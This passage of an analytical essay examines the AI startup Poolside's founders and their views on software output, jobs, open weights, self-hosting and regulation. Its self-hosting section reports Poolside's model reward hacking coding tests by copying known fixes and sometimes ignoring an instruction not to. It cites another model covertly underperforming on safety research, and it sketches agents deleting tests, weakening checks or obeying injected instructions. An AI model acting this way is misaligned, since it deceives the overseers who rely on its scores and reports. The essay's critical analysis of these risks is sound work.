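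Warner anticipated this in 2024, when he called correctness the most important challenge and said the checks between writing code and releasing it would have to move into the models. The company that He and colleagues studied has started to make that change by automating much of its review. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens once AI leads the whole process, but it shows that while developers lead, most of the extra code doesn't become extra software.

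The thousandfold forecast is more plausible for lines of code than for released software. Suppose three billion people eventually create software, 30 times Warner's starting figure, and each produces as much as the developers in the study did with AI. The world would then write about 520 times as many lines of code, but release only 39 times as much software. Both figures are generous, since most newcomers would produce less than a working developer. Tools not much better than today's could conceivably bring a thousandfold increase in code, but not in released software.

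Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

The founders could fairly object that much of the software they have in mind would never reach an app store. The study leaves out companies' internal software, a large part of Poolside's market, and it can't count scripts that an agent runs once and deletes. If such scripts make up most of the growth, the forecast could come true without most people noticing, and the amount of software would be a bad measure of economic benefit.

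### Young workers

When Warner describes AI as a patient senior colleague, he assumes that the young worker has been hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment in the top 40% with employment in the rest.

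Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap among younger workers came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

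Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys and when they account for education. But AI is probably responsible for part of it, because the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has widened since 2025, long after interest rates peaked.

The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. If AI is freeing up as much screen time as Kant predicted, employers have not yet responded by cutting office jobs on a large scale.

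The results are mixed for Warner. Where people mainly use AI to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, which fits his preference for magnifying a workforce. Employment fell mostly where AI mainly does the task itself. He and colleagues also found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers, so beginners who get a job can benefit from the tools. But people learn judgment largely through practice, and companies that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to check AI's work later. An AI tutor might shorten the training, but it can't help someone who never gets the job. Severance pay and retraining for laid-off staff can't help that person either.

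## Who should control powerful AI: Europe, open models and risk

In 2024 both founders thought very few companies could afford to compete for AGI. Warner told Penn State that year that fewer than 15 companies in the world had clusters of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and that only four or five of those were startups. A few months later, in November, Kant described tiers of companies, 14 in all, including Poolside. The two counts are similar because both were based mainly on chips.

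At the time Kant treated concentration as a commercial question, telling Benaich that the market might become either an oligopoly or a broad commodity market. By July 2026 he saw it as a question of power. He told Latent Space that he would rather live in a world with 100 companies building foundation models than one with five, "even if I was one of the five". He said that if in 2015 he had picked up a novel in which a handful of companies created all of the world's intelligence, he would have taken it for a dystopia.

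His main objection is that a few people would hold great power with few checks on them. One company could bias what its model tells people, or switch it off. Every developer also builds biases into its models, some by accident, so he wants people and countries to be able to choose a supplier they trust. He was especially struck that some AI companies forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. He thinks they have every right to do so but finds it "insane" that everyone accepts it.

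Poolside set out to be the first company to reach AGI, and Kant is open about having changed course. He and Warner returned to open models at the start of 2026. He says they could do so only because Poolside was not at the frontier, since a leading lab has too much capital and too many expectations tied to its plans. The founders therefore turned against a winner-takes-all market when they were unlikely to win it and had little to lose by opposing it, though their argument may still be right.

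### Whether openness would produce 100 companies

Kant distinguishes between releasing a model's weights and publishing the research behind it. He compares weights to a binary, a finished program without its source code. Releasing them creates more users of AI, because people can run and modify the model, but they can't work out how to build another one. Publishing the research could create more builders.

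Published research matters because the final training run is often not the main expense. Poolside (2026) trained Laguna S 2.1 in under four weeks on 4,000 GPUs. That is at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, or about $5 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. Kant says most of the cost lies in the work beforehand, and a newcomer who can read about Poolside's failed experiments doesn't have to pay to repeat them. A hundred companies could plausibly build models of this size.

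In their August 2026 letter to investors, excerpted by Latent Space, Warner and Kant wrote that the computing power needed at the frontier was "going vertical". They expect open models to turn human-level AI into a commodity, "while super intelligence will likely not be". If they are right, many companies would compete to sell AI that does ordinary office work, and a few would own the systems that exceed human ability. Kant had called a similar outcome dystopian a month earlier, and the published excerpts contain no proposal for avoiding it.

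Power over AI is also concentrated in the supply of chips. One of the Latent Space hosts suggested that Nvidia had more power than the US government, because it decides who gets computing power. Kant said he needed to think about that, but argued that Nvidia allows others to compete, whereas a government could forbid them to build models at all. Nvidia was already an investor in Poolside, and a month later it agreed to license the company's Model Factory and hire much of its team. TNW counts this as Nvidia's third such deal, after Groq for $20 billion and Enfabrica for about $900 million, and notes that the structure can avoid the regulatory review that a purchase might bring.

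Because the license is non-exclusive, Poolside could sell the same software to others. That would probably do more to create new model companies than releasing another set of weights.

### From Paris to "the West"

Press reports have disagreed about Poolside's nationality since 2023. That year Sifted, which covers European startups, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had raised $126 million and decided to move its headquarters to Paris. The French billionaire Xavier Niel and the American firm Felicis led the round. Other investors included Rodolphe Saadé, a French shipping magnate, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Fortune (2023) wrote that Poolside's "American founders chose Paris", although Kant calls himself European, and Fortune (2024) still described the company as Paris-based.

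Poolside later told Sifted that its headquarters had remained in the US. In July 2026, Kant told Latent Space that Poolside had been an American company "from day zero" and that the story that it wasn't had haunted it for years. Most likely, Poolside was always legally American but based much of its early research in Europe, and the French investors and the press emphasized the move more than the founders now do.

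Kant says Poolside has a presence in Europe because of its search for talent. Early on, the founders decided not to hire researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they expected a bidding war. They looked everywhere else, from Serbia to Singapore, and opened offices in Paris and London. He thinks this slowed Poolside at first, because its employees missed out on the know-how that circulates informally in Silicon Valley. He says it helped later, because they had learned to solve problems themselves and very few left.

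He told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that Americans were far more willing to take risks than anyone else, and that Europe was "still a mindset shift away". As a young man, around the time of the financial crisis, he had written America off, until somebody showed him how often others had wrongly done the same.

Poolside's own funding only partly supports his view. It suggests that Europe lacks very large sums to invest more than it lacks willingness to take risks. French investors, including a public bank, took a considerable risk by backing Poolside before it had released a model. But when the company sought $500 million in 2024, an American firm, Bain Capital Ventures, was in talks to lead the round.

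By the summer of 2026, Poolside was presenting itself as a supplier to the whole West. "The West needs open-weight models it can trust, run, and build on," Warner said in the July announcement of Laguna S 2.1. Poolside argued that Chinese labs made most of the leading open-weight models, while American labs were restricting their best systems to closed services and government-controlled releases.

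The announcement overstated the gap in the market. Poolside said that no Western lab had released an open-weight model of this size for 11 months. But Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), published the same day, compares Laguna S with two Western models of almost exactly that size, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and the French model Mistral Small 4. Both scored far below Laguna S, so Poolside could fairly have said that the West had lacked a *good* open-weight model of this size. The announcement also left out Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model that scored 88.3% on a test of work in a terminal, against 70.2% for Laguna S.

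For a customer that will run the model itself, the better reason to choose a Western model is trust in how it was made. The developer chose the training data and rewards, and a buyer can't easily detect a bias or hidden weakness by inspecting billions of parameters. Publishing research also helps, because it lets buyers check more of the process. TNW's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* describes the appeal as avoiding sending data to a foreign provider, but a Chinese open-weight model running on a German company's own servers sends nothing to China either.

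Open weights also make the supplier's nationality less important over time. A European ministry that has downloaded Laguna S can go on using it whatever happens to Poolside or to relations with Washington. But it can't count on getting a successor, as the Nvidia deal showed within a month.

### What self-hosting controls

Poolside gave customers control over where its model ran long before it released any weights. With an ordinary cloud service, a developer's tools send code to the supplier's servers. Poolside instead installs its model inside the customer's systems, so that, as Kant put it at Davos, "the AI is coming to your data". At the time, it sold only to organizations with at least 3,000 developers. Its customers include banks, governments and defense organizations, for which a leak or software failure can do serious damage.

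Self-hosting lets these customers keep their source code on their own machines, and no supplier can withdraw the model, raise its price or replace it with a version that behaves differently. Self-hosting can also be cheaper. According to a summary that Latent Space relayed in August 2026, open models handled 40% of AT&T employees' AI use, and the company had cut its coding costs by 56%, with a 2% drop in quality.

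Self-hosting protects a bank from its supplier, but it doesn't determine what the model does once it is running. Suppose the bank gives an agent write access to its code and tells it to make a failing test pass. Even if no data leaves the building, the agent could delete the test, weaken a security check that was causing the failure, or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

Poolside found a mild example in its evaluations. While training Laguna S, its engineers used another model to look for "reward hacking", or getting a good score without doing the intended work. Early on they flagged fewer than 2% of attempts, but later they flagged more than half of the attempts on one family of coding tests. Laguna S had been finding the original fix for each problem on the web and applying it.

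Poolside argues that a coding agent should use solutions it finds online, and that doing so was a problem only because it spoiled the test. That is reasonable, since nobody had told the model not to. Poolside's engineers then added a sentence telling it not to, and the rate generally fell below 2% again. The instruction didn't solve the problem on two other tests, ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Those exceptions matter more to a bank than the average, because a bank needs to know when a model will ignore a rule.

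Poolside also praises Laguna S for finding "clever ways to get to the goal" when the direct approach isn't available. In one trial, the model had to prove a mathematical result on a machine without Python, so it found Perl and used that. This is useful when a program is missing, but dangerous when someone has deliberately withheld a permission. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a more troubling failure in a stronger system, GPT-6 Astra, which did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

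Control over deployment can still limit bad behavior. Poolside blocked parts of the internet during training to make cheating harder, and a customer can do the same or give an agent read-only access. But self-hosting makes the customer responsible for watching the agent. A company that runs its model as a service can spot misuse across all its customers and send everyone a fix. Poolside can't see what happens on a bank's private servers, and the bank wants the product because of that privacy.

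### Terminators, bots and misuse

In his clearest statement about danger, Warner told Penn State in 2024 that "the Terminator scenario with AI is not a real one." He gave no argument for this, and then warned about bots that poison online discussion, a threat he thought people were ignoring. He believed that most of the hostile exchanges on X already came from bots, and said users exposed them by replying with an order to ignore their instructions and write a poem about butterflies.

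He was right that manipulation deserves attention, though he cited no figures for the share of bots. But the other worry is easy to dismiss when it is framed as killer robots. A model doesn't need a body or a wish to harm anyone to work around a restriction or quietly do a job badly. As companies give such systems more access and check less of their work, these failures could become serious well before anything like a killer robot exists.

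Kant is more cautious. At Davos he said that fear is useful because it makes people alert, and that some of today's fears might one day prove "very warranted". When he warned against raising the alarm every year, he was talking about predictions that AGI was around the corner, not about safety. He also expected such a fast-developing technology to have "negative externalities", meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision. He didn't say what they would be, and most of that conversation was about work.

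By 2026 Kant was separating misuse, which he wanted governments to examine, from "doomsday scenarios", which he said nobody could confirm or rule out. That position is more defensible than Warner's, but it doesn't justify setting such scenarios aside, because uncertainty about an irreversible harm strengthens the case for preparing for it.

He also complained that people had been warning about misuse since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because of that fear. The alarm was premature, and it is fair to ask those who raised it for better evidence now. But a false alarm about GPT-2 is weak evidence about Laguna S, because GPT-2 struggled to stay coherent for a page, while Laguna S worked alone for 68 minutes and proved a result that had been open for half a century until January 2026.

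Neither founder said much about how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. A Latent Space host asked Kant whether AI companies should change how they regulate or train their models, including the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's safety barriers. Kant replied that he was excited about mixing different kinds of chips during reinforcement learning. The question was long and loosely worded, so he may have misunderstood it.

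### Regulation and the tobacco companies

Kant thinks elected governments should have more say in decisions about AI as it becomes more capable. He called it dangerous for any single company to make those decisions alone, and said he would accept democratic decisions he disagreed with. He also supported public safety institutes and better tests of what models can do. But he opposed any restriction on open models at their July 2026 level of capability, because he thought it would hurt innovation.

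He fears that rules meant to make AI safe would protect the companies already in the lead. He compared this with the ban on cigarette advertising, which he supports. He said the ban "effectively established an oligopoly" because new brands could no longer make themselves known. He argued that a similar mistake with AI would leave two or three companies able to build it. He admitted that the argument was self-serving, since Poolside was trying to catch up.

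Rules can favor large companies over startups when they impose a large fixed cost. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue will barely notice, while a startup may have to close. But Kant himself preferred rules that limit particular dangerous capabilities, by international agreement if possible, to rules that decide whether whole models may be available. Such limits would apply first to the most capable models, and if public institutes paid for the testing, small companies would bear little of the cost.

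He gave none of this detail, and his two aims are in tension. An agreement to limit a capability is easier to reach and enforce among five companies than among 100, especially if some of the 100 let anyone download their models.

### Weights that nobody can recall

One of the hosts urged caution, telling Kant that a company that withholds a model can change its mind later, but releasing one can't be undone. If a developer discovers that its closed model helps people write malware, it can block those requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this once thousands of people have copied a model's weights. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, which bypasses the safeguards it was released with.

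Having more companies makes this problem worse, because it takes only one to release a dangerous model. Suppose each of *N* companies can build such a model, and each independently has a 1% chance of misjudging it and releasing the weights. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99^*N*

That is about 5% with five companies and about 63% with 100. The true difference would be smaller, because real companies copy one another's decisions and few of the 100 would be able to build the most dangerous models. But the risk would still rise with the number of companies, a drawback of Kant's preferred world that he didn't discuss. His objection to companies making unilateral decisions also applies to releasing weights, since a company that does so decides for everyone.

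The other host replied that caution in one country doesn't stop developers elsewhere, which is also the best defense of Poolside's release of Laguna S. The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Anyone looking for help with an attack in July 2026 could have chosen Kimi K3, which was well ahead of Laguna S by Poolside's own figures, so Laguna S probably added very little risk. Its benefits depended less on being the best model available. Researchers can study the inside of an open model, which a closed service doesn't permit, and Poolside published the full record of every attempt in its final evaluations, so outsiders can check its scores and look for bad behavior.

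Nvidia also makes an economic case for open weights. In a July 2026 letter quoted in *A letter from Nvidia about open weight models* (Reece, 2026), the company argued that open weights let organizations use efficient, specialized models for most work and save the largest ones for the hardest problems. Nvidia gains from wider use because it sells chips to people who run either kind, but AT&T's reported savings suggest the argument is sound.

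The case for releasing models at the level of Laguna S is stronger. The danger was small, and open models give customers and governments some protection against the concentration Kant fears. But Poolside was planning to build much larger models, and the defense that something better is already available weakens as a developer approaches the frontier. It fails completely for whoever releases the most capable model.

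Kant accepts that open release has to stop at some point. He told Latent Space that supporting it forever was as wrong as demanding that all models be closed, and suggested that a developer might train a model differently or release a restricted version. He didn't say which capability would make him stop, or who would test for it.

Poolside's published safety material doesn't settle who should control powerful AI. A brief search found no safety framework or signed safety commitment from the company, and no comment by the founders on European AI regulation, though some may exist. In the notes accompanying *Laguna M.1-base*, Poolside asks users to follow its acceptable use policy, gives an address for reporting safety concerns, and advises against bypassing the model's guardrails without adding equivalent protections. This is the raw version of the model, without the later training that teaches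 a model to follow or refuse instructions, so it has few guardrails to bypass. Its license lets anyone use and modify it freely.

Poolside was more careful with the raw version of Laguna S, which people have to request by email, although it doesn't give safety as the reason. A published threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release would be a firmer protection, and Kant's account of why he changed his mind is a good argument for setting one early. He said that Poolside could choose openness only because it had not yet reached the frontier, where money and expectations make it hard to change course. A company that waits until it reaches the frontier to set a threshold will face the same pressure.
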